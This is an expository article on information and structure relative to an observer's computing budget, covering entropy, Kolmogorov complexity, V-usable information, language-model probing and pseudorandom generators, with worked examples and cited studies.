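# Information and structure relative to an observer's computing budget

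## Information, noise and computing budgets: the basic concepts

Information theory measures how much there is to learn from data. Its two classical measures, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, ignore how long the learning takes. Here, an observer is anything that tries to predict, compress or explain data, such as a person, a file compressor or a neural network. The classical measures suit an observer that can finish any computation. Real observers cannot, so a string generated by a simple rule may look random to all of them. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have defined randomness relative to an observer with a limited computing budget, meaning the number of steps, or the set of predictors, that the observer may use. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026)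 have since brought the idea to machine learning, with definitions of information and of structure. The observer's limits also matter for natural latents, a proposal for which concepts different minds must share.

### One ciphertext, two observers

A sender wants to encrypt a 10,000-bit message, which is 2,000 letters of English text at five bits a letter. The sender picks a 128-bit key at random. A cipher stretches the key into 10,000 bits that look random, and the sender adds these to the message bit by bit, where 1 + 1 counts as 0 (an operation called exclusive-or). The sum is the ciphertext. Anyone who has the key can produce the same 10,000 bits and add them to the ciphertext, which restores the message.

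Now suppose an observer has the ciphertext, knows the cipher and knows that the message is in English, but lacks the key. With unlimited computing power, it can try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep those that turn the ciphertext into English. Because the key and ciphertext together determine the message, the observer can be no more uncertain about the message than about the key, so its uncertainty is at most 128 bits. In fact almost none remains, because the message has 2,000 letters, far more than are needed to pin down a unique key. Dividing the key's length by the redundancy of English gives a rough count of the letters needed. Course slides from the University of Virginia (2001) put that redundancy at 3.4 bits a letter, because naming a letter picked at random from 26 takes 4.7 bits and a letter of real text needs only about 1.3. This gives a count of 38 letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of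 information theory, used a lower redundancy of about 2.3 bits a letter in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which gives a count of 55.

There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so a machine that tests a trillion per second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years to try half of them. Unless the cipher has a weakness, an observer who must finish within a lifetime cannot, in practice, distinguish its output from 10,000 coin tosses.

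The length of the key alone does not produce this effect. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, the key is one of 26! arrangements, or about 88 bits. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key per microsecond would take trillions of years to try them all. Yet people solve these ciphers by hand, because they can guess the key a piece at a time. By Shannon's estimate, counting the letters in a 200-letter ciphertext cuts the number of candidate keys by a factor of about 10¹². The noise in the first example therefore depends on the absence of any such shortcut, and nobody has proved that a practical short-key cipher has none. Cryptographers rely on the conjecture that one-way functions exist. These functions are fast to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert them on typical outputs.

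The security of the one-time pad does not depend on any conjecture. The key consists of 10,000 random bits, as many as the message has, and the sender adds them directly to the message. An observer who tries every key gets every possible 10,000-bit string exactly once, including every English text of 2,000 letters, so the ciphertext gives the observer no new reason to favor one text over another. Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message. Textbooks such as Smart's *Cryptography* distinguish this information-theoretic security from computational security.

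### Entropy, mutual information and processing

The example has used "uncertainty" loosely. Shannon's entropy makes it exact. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a key picked uniformly at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities has 128 bits. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) describe entropy as the uncertainty of an observer who knows the probabilities but has not yet seen the outcome, or equally as how much that observer learns on average by looking. By Shannon's coding theorem, the best code for a random variable X with entropy H(X) uses, on average, at least H(X) bits and at most one bit more, so a thousand tosses of the biased coin can be encoded in about 470 bits on average. Entropy is therefore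 already relative to an observer in that it depends on which probabilities the observer knows, but it does not depend on what the observer can compute.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one sees Y. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten, H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference that Y makes:

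I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

which in this case is 0.53 bits. The data processing inequality concerns what happens when somebody works on Y without any further access to X. Whatever Z they produce, I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). If a second messenger passes on the report and garbles it one time in ten again, the result is wrong 18% of the time and tells only 0.32 bits about the toss.

With M for the message, K for the key and C for the ciphertext, the argument about the unlimited observer takes one line:

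H(M|C) ≤ H(M,K|C) = H(K|C) + H(M|K,C) = H(K|C) ≤ 128.

The term H(M|K,C) is zero because the key and ciphertext together determine the message. At 1.3 bits per letter, the message has an entropy of about 2,600 bits, so the mutual information between message and ciphertext is at least 2,470 bits. For the one-time pad, H(M|C) equals H(M), so the mutual information is zero.

Searching through all the keys is a computation on the ciphertext alone, so by the data processing inequality its output, the readable message, has no more mutual information with M than the ciphertext had. This is true, but it does not help an observer who cannot carry out the search. Xu and colleagues make the same argument with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The text and the ciphertext have the same mutual information with any label one might want to predict, such as the topic, but any human reader or learning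 program will predict it better from the text. Xu and colleagues accept the inequality for communication channels, where it limits how much information gets through, but object to using it to explain learning, because much of learning consists of turning data into a form that is easier to predict from.

### Kolmogorov complexity and why nobody can compute it

Entropy is a property of a source with known probabilities. A source that sends one of two fixed messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if each message is a thick book. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the information in an individual string. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. Its K is small because the program needs only a loop of fixed length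 and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write down. The first 10,000 binary digits of π also have a short program, though they look patternless. Most strings have no such program, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and so fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of length n has a complexity below n − k. For example, fewer than one in a thousand 10,000-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

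The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. For short strings that constant can dominate K(x), so the theory is mainly about how K grows as strings get longer. For long strings drawn from a computable distribution, the expected Kolmogorov complexity is roughly the entropy, in agreement with Shannon's theory.

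No program computes K for every string. If one did, a second program could use it to take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. The second program and its input m together describe that string in about 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant. For m equal to a million, this is 40 bits plus the constant. For large enough m, the description is far shorter than m bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being at least m.

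An observer can still approximate K(x) from above by running all short programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but the observer cannot tell when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can decide whether it will ever stop. Grünwald and Vitányi note that in practice people estimate K(x) by the size of the file that a compressor such as gzip produces from x.

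Such an estimate can be very far off. Suppose the message is the 10,000 ones, encrypted with the 128-bit key. The ciphertext has a short description: 14 bits for the number, 128 bits for the key, and a fixed amount for the cipher's program. Gzip will still leave the file at about its full length. Finding the short program takes a lot of computation, but running it takes a fraction of a second, so the ciphertext would still count as simple if the definition of K admitted only fast programs. Finzi and colleagues find the same for the output of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that passes for noise.

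### What counts as fast

The definition of noise for a fast observer depends on what "fast" means, which in computer science is usually polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. At n = 128, n³ is about two million, while 2ⁿ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ.

This is a statement about growth, so strictly speaking it does not apply to a single cipher with a 128-bit key, where trying all the keys takes a fixed, though enormous, number of steps. The definition needs a family of ciphers with keys of every length k, and an observer whose number of steps grows at most polynomially in k. This limit is loose, since a running time of k¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial. Researchers accept it mostly because it is convenient. A polynomial-time program that calls another one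 polynomially many times still runs in polynomial time, so proofs do not depend on the type of computer. Finzi and colleagues suggest that, for neural networks, the difference between quadratic or cubic time and higher powers may also matter.

A fast observer may also succeed by luck, and a definition has to allow for that. Someone who guesses a k-bit key blindly succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A quantity that depends on k is negligible if, for every power c, it is below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. The probability 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, since it is below 1/k¹⁰ from k = 59 onwards and eventually falls below any other such bound. A success probability of 1/k³ is not negligible. At k = 128 it is about one in two million, so an observer who can make two million attempts can expect to succeed about once. The definitions of "fast" and "negligible" fit together because repeating an attempt polynomially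 many times leaves a negligible chance of success negligible.

### Three ways to bound an observer

Cryptographers limit the observer's **running time**. Finzi and colleagues apply a version of this limit to probabilistic models. They call a model T-time if, for strings of length n, it can both draw a sample and compute the probability of any given string within T(n) steps.

Xu and colleagues instead fix a **set of allowed predictors**, V. Each predictor takes X, or no input at all, and returns probabilities for Y. If V contains every polynomial-time program, it amounts to a time limit, but V can also be much narrower in ways that have little to do with time. For example, let X be two fair random bits and let Y be 1 exactly when they differ. A lookup table with four rows predicts Y perfectly. A predictor that only computes a weighted sum of the two bits and turns it into a probability does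 no better than a coin toss, no matter what weights it uses or how long it runs.

Both of these limits apply to the predictor the observer ends up using, but not to how the observer finds it. Suppose a sender keeps one key for a thousand messages. A program with that key written into it decrypts them all quickly, so it respects any reasonable time limit and belongs to the set of all fast predictors. Measured by the best predictor in that set, the messages are fully readable. Cryptographic definitions avoid this by drawing the key at random after fixing the observer's program. For an observer that has to learn its predictor from examples, a third limit, **what a learning procedure reaches from limited data**, is more natural.

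A shortage of data can limit an observer with any amount of computing power. Shannon gave the example of a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and has only 26 keys. The uncertainty about the key is 4.7 bits before any text arrives, 4.1 bits after one letter and 2.0 after three, and it reaches zero, to his precision, only after the fifth. Learners with larger sets of predictors tend to need more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating, from N samples, how much X helps to predict Y for an observer limited to a set of predictors V. The bound typically shrinks like 1/√N and grows with the richness of V, because a rich set contains predictors that fit the sample by accident.

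The search can also fail. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error, and these steps are not guaranteed to lead to the best network of that shape. Finzi and colleagues mention, in a footnote, the option of counting only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network. Of these limits, this one comes closest to describing an actual learner and is the hardest to prove anything about.

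### How much can it predict, and how much of that is pattern?

Finzi and colleagues distinguish random content from structural content. Configuration files full of randomly generated keys and hashes are almost all random content, and so is a photograph of an animal with its pixels shuffled. The original photograph and the source code of an algorithm contain a lot of structure that a model can learn.

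One number cannot describe both how much of the data an observer can predict and how much pattern the data contain. A fast observer can predict a string of 10,000 ones completely with a one-line model. It can predict nothing about an equally long ciphertext of an English message, and its best model, which treats each bit as a fair coin toss, is also one line long. English text of the same length is partly predictable, but it needs by far the longest model, which includes spelling, grammar and some knowledge of the world. Usable information and pseudorandomness concern how much the observer can predict. Sophistication and epiplexity concern pattern, and measure the size of the model part of a description of the data.

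Both answers can change with the budget. If the observer has enough time to search the keys, its best account of that ciphertext changes from a series of fair coin flips to English text encrypted by a cipher with a 128-bit key.

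## Usable information: what a given set of predictors can extract

Usable information measures how much X helps to predict Y when the observer may use only the predictors in a fixed set V. Xu and colleagues define it using the log loss. A predictor f that receives the value x assigns a probability f[x](y) to each outcome y, and if y occurs, its loss is −log₂ f[x](y) bits. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 0.15 bits if it was nine tenths. Xu and colleagues write ∅ for the input when a predictor receives no data.

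### Loss with the data and loss without

The conditional V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach when they see X:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V.

Here E stands for the average over pairs (X, Y), and inf for the value that the predictors in V can get as close to as one likes, even if none of them attains it. The V-entropy H_V(Y) is the same quantity with ∅ in place of X. V-information, the formal name of usable information, is the drop from one to the other:

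I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues add a condition on V called optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can return a distribution P, V must also contain a predictor that returns P for every input, including ∅, so the observer can always ignore X.

Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when X and Y are independent. Without this condition, both guarantees can fail. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, X is unrelated to it, and the predictors can give even odds without input but must put 90% on one side once they see X. Their loss would rise from 1 bit to 1.74, and X would contain −0.74 bits about Y. If they had to put 90% on one side only when they had no input, X would seem to contain 0.74 bits about Y. Logistic regression and most neural networks meet the condition, because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore their input.

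Shannon's mutual information is one of two familiar special cases of V-information. A predictor's average loss equals H(Y|X) plus a nonnegative penalty for any gap between its probabilities and the true ones. If V contains every function, some predictor in V has no gap, so V-information equals mutual information.

For the other case, let every predictor in V return a normal distribution with variance ½, centered on a linear function of x plus a constant. With natural logarithms, the loss is the squared error of the prediction plus a constant, which cancels in the subtraction. The usable information is then the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear regression. This equals Var(Y) × R², where R², the coefficient of determination, is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. R² therefore measures usable information for an observer who can only fit straight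 lines. But if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the best line is flat, so R² is zero even though the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

### Exclusive-or under logistic regression

Suppose again that X is two fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and Y is their exclusive-or. Since X determines Y and Y is a fair bit, the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be logistic regression, which computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it to a probability that Y = 1. A score of zero gives a probability of 1/2, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

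| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Score from the two bits | Score with the product added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | −c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b | c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b | −c |

Without input, the best predictor gives even odds and has a loss of 1 bit. With the two bits as input, the scores in the two rows where Y = 1 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores in the two rows where Y = 0, so the average score is the same for both labels whatever the weights. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, spreading the scores around that average cannot reduce the loss, and the best predictor still gives even odds in every row. The loss stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is 0 bits.

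With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the predictor can use the score c(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ − 1), which equals c when the bits differ and −c when they agree. At c = 5 the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as c grows. No setting of the weights makes the loss exactly zero, but its infimum is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

Multiplying two bits is a computation on X alone, yet it raised the usable information from 0 to 1. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, because an unlimited observer who has X can compute t(X) for any function t and then apply any predictor to the result. Logistic regression on the two bits can't multiply them first. The inequality holds for a limited set of predictors V and a function t if running t before any predictor in V always gives another predictor in V. The set of all polynomial-time programs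 has this property for every t that runs in polynomial time. For an observer with that budget, fast processing creates no usable information, but a long search for a key can.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets by measuring usable information, rejects that description because a new feature only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since Shannon's inequality still holds for mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity.

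Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction. Suppose the observer has to guess the pair of bits from Y. Without Y, the four pairs are equally likely and the loss is 2 bits. A logistic regression with four outcomes can assign different probabilities for Y = 0 and Y = 1, which leaves two candidate pairs and cuts the loss to 1 bit. So I_V(Y→X) is 1 bit, while I_V(X→Y) is 0. Cryptographers rely on this kind of asymmetry in one-way functions. If V contains all fast programs, the input of such a function provides far more V-information about the output than the output provides about the input.

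### Estimates from a finite sample

In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so the observer has to estimate V-information from N examples. The simplest estimate takes the lowest average loss on the sample, with and without X, and subtracts. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error of this estimate is at most

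4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of V. It measures how well the losses of predictors in V can match a random sequence of plus and minus signs on N examples, and so how easily V fits noise. The guarantee is loose. If B = 5, which rules out probabilities below about 0.7%, then with N = 10,000 and 95% confidence the second term alone is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits. Estimators of mutual information in high dimensions have more serious problems. One popular estimator, CPC, can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128, even when the true value is larger.

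Three experiments in the same paper compare the two approaches. In the first, Xu and colleagues tried to recover which variables depend directly on which, given that the links form a tree. The classical method picks the tree whose links have the highest total mutual information, and they replaced mutual information with V-information. They simulated 7 to 20 variables, each with ten dimensions. In one simulation, V-information with a simple Gaussian family recovered the correct tree from about 100 samples. It made fewer errors than three estimators of mutual information at every sample size, even though the Gaussian family did not match the process that generated the data.

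The task in the second experiment was to infer which genes regulate which from 660 simulated measurements of 20 genes. V-information with cubic polynomials ranked the true links better than four standard estimators of mutual information did.

The third is closest to the theory. Xu and colleagues took 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits and used an image-prediction network as V. V-information was lower between frames that were further apart, and the resulting tree put the frames in the right order. They then made the motion deterministic, so that every pair of frames had the same mutual information and the classical method could not order them. V-information still recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart. For a limited predictor, a nearby frame is more useful than a distant one, even when an unlimited observer could compute any frame from any other.

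### Single examples and whole datasets

V-information is an average over a distribution. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, divided it among single examples. Let g be the best predictor in V without input and g′ the best one with input. The pointwise V-information of an example (x, y) is

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

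Suppose three labels are equally common, so g gives each a probability of one third. If g′ gives the correct label 0.9, the example has 1.43 bits of usable information. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the example has −2.74 bits, and the observer would have done better to ignore the input. The average of these values over the distribution is the V-information. To estimate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model twice, once on the texts with their labels and once on the labels with blank text, and compared the two models on held-out examples.

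The main observer was BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, so the figures measure what a model of that period could use. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its examples averaged between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information, depending on the label, out of a possible 1.58. Shuffling the words reduced this by less than 0.1 bits for each label. Removing the first sentence left between 0.55 and 0.59 bits. The task is about the relation between the two sentences, so about half of what BERT used must have come from patterns of wording in the second sentence that revealed the label. Other researchers had already found such patterns in SNLI by different methods.

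In a dataset for detecting hate speech, posts had 0.724 bits of usable information about their labels. After Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted every word except 50 potentially offensive ones, 0.490 bits remained. The method also turned up labeling errors. The sentence "Cynthia chewed" was among the ten hardest in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. It was labeled ungrammatical and scored −3.5 bits, and Ethayarajh and colleagues judged the label to be wrong.

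Comparisons between datasets need more care. BERT extracted less from CoLA than from SNLI, but CoLA has only two labels, so no observer could extract more than 1 bit.

When the models in this study were trained too long on SNLI, their V-information on held-out examples fell well before their accuracy did, because they gave the right label a lower probability long before they began to choose the wrong one. Estimates from held-out data tend to be too low because a predictor that underfits or overfits its training data cannot, on average, beat the best predictor in V.

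Estimates from the training data have the opposite problem. If 200 examples have 20 input features of pure noise and a coin toss for the label, fitting a logistic regression lowers the loss on those same examples by about 0.07 bits, by the usual large-sample approximation, although the true V-information is zero. Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, point out this upward bias for continuous X and discrete Y, and find it even when V consists of shallow neural networks. They correct for it by subtracting the estimate that the same procedure gives when X and Y are independent, a condition that can be imitated by shuffling the labels.

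This correction can be too large. A network large enough to memorize every label will reach zero loss on the shuffled data too, so the difference is zero even if X predicts Y. Ghosh and Motani therefore compute the corrected estimate for a series of increasingly complex sets of predictors, ending with V, and keep the largest. They prove that this is a tighter lower bound on the true V-information than the uncorrected estimate, and report that it outperforms other methods at estimating mutual information.

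In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) measured how far online shops have adapted to AI agents. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over products on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions with and without the text of the listing. Listings from after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision than earlier ones, which is over 40% of the largest increase possible. Product text whose wording is set by regulation showed no such change, and a study with human readers found little or no change. The rise means that the text makes the agent's choice more predictable, but agents do not necessarily select more products, and the observational data do not prove that sellers were aiming at agents.

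### The choice of V and the cost of the search

The result depends partly on the analyst's choice of V. In the exclusive-or example, the answer is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for a lookup table. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept this and treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which one variable encodes another. They advise choosing V for reasons outside the theory. That works when the observer is given in advance, as with a particular language model that reads shop listings.

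V-information works less well when the aim is to keep information from an unknown observer. Xu and colleagues tested methods that learn features of people's records meant to stop a classifier from recovering a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. These methods usually train the features against one type of classifier, which amounts to minimizing V-information for that type. The features hid the attribute from that type but often not from others. In one case, a two-layer network recovered it with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zero V-information is no evidence about predictors outside V, so anyone who needs secrecy has to choose V to include every predictor an attacker might use.

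If V is large, its best predictor may be very hard to find, but the infimum still counts it. For example, V may contain a fast program with a sender's reused key written into it. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their RSA example by letting V be a class of language-processing functions, for which a ciphertext has about zero usable information.

How hard it is to find a good predictor matters without encryption too. Suppose one representation stores a label in one of ten coordinates and another stores it in one of ten thousand. For linear predictors, both have the same V-information about the label. But a learner needs more examples for the second, because more irrelevant coordinates will match the label by chance.

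This objection applies less to published estimates than to the definition, because the estimates measure what trained predictors achieved. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that, for models as large as Llama, training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor, and that they assume it does. If this assumption is false, the estimate depends on the training procedure and the amount of data as well as on V.

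A more direct reply is to measure how much information learning the predictor takes. Codelength probes do this by counting the bits needed to describe the predictor as well as its errors. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) encode the training labels one after another with a model that learns as it goes, then subtract the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same labels. The difference is the amount of predictive structure, in bits, that the model learned from the training data. V-information remains the right measure for someone who already has the predictor or has the resources to look for it.

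### Probes of language models

The choice of V, the set of allowed predictors, has been most disputed in research on what language models represent. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations for a word and predicts a property such as its part of speech. A probe may score well because the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe has learned to work it out from whatever information about the sentence the activations preserve.

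In the exclusive-or example, a network with one hidden layer extracts 1 bit from the raw bits, because it can compute the product itself, and 1 bit from the version that includes the product. As a probe, it therefore cannot distinguish a representation that includes the product from one that does not. Logistic regression can, since it extracts 0 bits from the raw bits and 1 bit from the version with the product. Held-out data would not reveal the network's limitation as a probe, because the network has learned the true rule and predicts new examples perfectly. A test with shuffled labels would not reveal it either, since it only detects memorizing.

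Hewitt and colleagues describe how researchers disagreed about how complex a probe should be. Some, including Hewitt and Liang in 2019, argued for simple probes. Pimentel and co-authors argued in 2020 for complex ones, because they held that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property. But by the data processing inequality, no representation has more mutual information with a property than the sentence it came from does, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel's group concluded that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. A code that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does, but is much less useful.

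The argument for simple probes is stronger if the question is what work the language model has already done, because a probe that can do the same work can score well whether or not the model has done it. The argument does not settle how simple the probe should be, and Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct family of probes. A good score also does not show that the model uses the property, because it measures only what the probe can extract.

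Their own contribution concerns the baseline. Researchers commonly subtract the score of a probe on plain word embeddings, which represent each word without its context, from the score on a deeper layer. This can mislead. A layer that encoded only the parts of speech that the word alone leaves open would score below the embeddings, although it adds something they lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the embedding B to both probes and the layer R to only one of them:

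I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

The exclusive-or example shows how this conditional V-information differs from Shannon's version. For logistic regression, the two input bits provide no information about Y, and their product alone provides 0.31 bits. Given the two input bits, the product adds a full bit. It adds no Shannon information, because anyone who has the input bits can multiply them.

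Hewitt and colleagues applied the method with linear probes to ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its embeddings. With plain subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the embeddings and the second had 0.16, which made it look as if the network were losing this information. With conditioning, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack also lasted into deeper layers, and most of the information that faded was already in the embeddings. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

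## Pseudorandomness: structure that no fast test can find

A lookup table can predict the exclusive-or of two bits perfectly, but logistic regression extracts no information about it from the same bits because its set of predictors is too narrow. Cryptographers need patterns that stay hidden from a much larger set, which includes every polynomial-time program. Such patterns exist if one-way functions exist.

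### One-way functions and generators

A function f is one-way if some polynomial-time program computes it and, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm A and uniformly random n-bit input x,

Pr[A(f(x)) ∈ f⁻¹(f(x))] ≤ negl(n).

Here negl(n) is a negligible quantity, and f⁻¹(f(x)) is the set of all inputs with the same output as x. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input in this set. Because x is random, a one-way function may still be easy to invert on rare inputs. In *On one-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) list candidate one-way functions based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and note that a quantum computer could break the first two.

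A pseudorandom generator G is a polynomial-time function that stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. For every randomized polynomial-time test D, which reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ negl(k),

where u is a uniformly random n-bit string. The left side is the advantage of D. Suppose a bad generator simply writes its seed twice. A test that compares the two halves outputs 1 on everything the generator produces and on only one in 2ᵏ random strings, so its advantage is close to 1. Against an unlimited observer every generator is bad. With a 128-bit seed and 1,000 bits of output, at most one string in 2⁸⁷² has a seed, and a test that tries all the seeds will find out whether a given string has one.

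The definition covers every fast use of random numbers, including uses the generator's designers didn't anticipate. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that can pick its comparison points at random. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with a generator's bits than with true coin tosses, timing it would be a fast way to tell the two apart, and the generator would not be pseudorandom. They also describe JAX, a machine-learning library that makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

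### From a test to a next-bit predictor

A string could also count as noise if no fast program can use the earlier bits to guess the next one correctly noticeably more than half the time. Finzi and colleagues credit Andrew Yao (1982) with proving that this definition is equivalent to the one based on tests.

Suppose a predictor guesses bit i of the generator's output correctly with probability ½ + δ. A test can run the predictor on the first i − 1 bits of a string and output 1 when the guess matches bit i. On a random string the guess matches with probability exactly ½, so the test distinguishes the generator's output from random strings with advantage δ.

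The other direction turns a test into a predictor by what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. Suppose D outputs 1 more often on the generator's output than on noise, by a margin ε. (If it does so less often, reverse its answers.)

1. For each i from 0 to n, let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits come from coin tosses. H₀ is pure noise, and Hₙ is the generator's output.
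2. Let pᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. The n differences pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ add up to pₙ − p₀ = ε, so at least one of them is ε/n or more. Fix that i.
3. Hᵢ and Hᵢ₋₁ differ only in how bit i arises. In Hᵢ it comes from the generator and in Hᵢ₋₁ from a coin.
4. To predict bit i from the first i − 1 bits, toss a coin to get a candidate b, fill the remaining places with more coin tosses and run D on the result. If D outputs 1, guess b. Otherwise guess the opposite.
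5. Let q be the probability that D outputs 1 when b happens to be right, and q′ the same probability when b is wrong. Then pᵢ = q and pᵢ₋₁ = (q + q′)/2. The guess is right with probability ½q + ½(1 − q′), which equals ½ + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ and is therefore at least ½ + ε/n.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the predictor is right at least 50.01% of the time at some position. The guaranteed advantage over guessing, ε/n, is small, but it is not negligible if ε is not, because n is polynomial in the seed length. A program that does not know the best position can pick one at random and still have an advantage of ε/n on average.

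The next-bit version connects pseudorandomness to usable information. If a fast predictor had an average log loss of 1 − δ bits on the next bit, then guessing each value with the probability the predictor gives it would succeed with probability at least ½ + 0.34δ. A pseudorandom generator rules this out unless δ is negligible, so the earlier bits of its output give fast predictors only a negligible amount of usable information about the next one. But well past the first 128 bits of output from a 128-bit seed, the earlier bits typically determine the seed and therefore the next bit, so their mutual information with the next bit is a full bit if that bit is balanced.

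### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists, and a proof would settle the most famous open question in computer science by showing that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve, and NP is the class for which a polynomial-time program can check a proposed proof of a "yes". Suppose P = NP, and take any fast function f and an output y. The question "does some x that begins with 0 satisfy f(x) = y?" is in NP because a fast program can check any proposed x, so a fast program can also answer it. The answer gives the first bit of an x that satisfies f(x) = y. Repeating the question for each later bit, with the earlier bits fixed, gives the rest of x, so f is not one-way.

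The reverse implication is open. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reviews two of the possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Heuristica, P differs from NP, but fast programs solve every NP problem on almost all inputs. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, yet every candidate one-way function is easy to invert. Nobody knows whether we live in either world.

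Researchers have, however, proved many equivalences. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The converse, that a pseudorandom generator gives a one-way function, is easier to prove. Suppose a generator stretches a k-bit seed to 2k bits, and a fast algorithm could invert it by finding a seed for a given output. A test could run that algorithm on any string and check whether the seed it returns reproduces the string. At most one string in 2ᵏ has a seed, so the test would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings with a large advantage.

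### Entropy as a fast observer measures it

Cryptographers have also defined entropies for observers with limited computing power. They start from min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely outcome. If X is a 1,000-bit string that is all zeros half the time and uniformly random otherwise, its Shannon entropy is about 501 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because guessing all zeros succeeds half the time.

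HILL entropy is named after the initials of Håstad and his co-authors. *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015) defines X as having HILL entropy of at least k if there is a distribution Y with min-entropy of at least k that no test of size s can tell from X with an advantage above ε. An extractor is a procedure that produces nearly uniform bits from a source with enough min-entropy. According to *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013), one practical reason to want high HILL entropy is that an extractor produces pseudorandom bits when the source has only HILL entropy.

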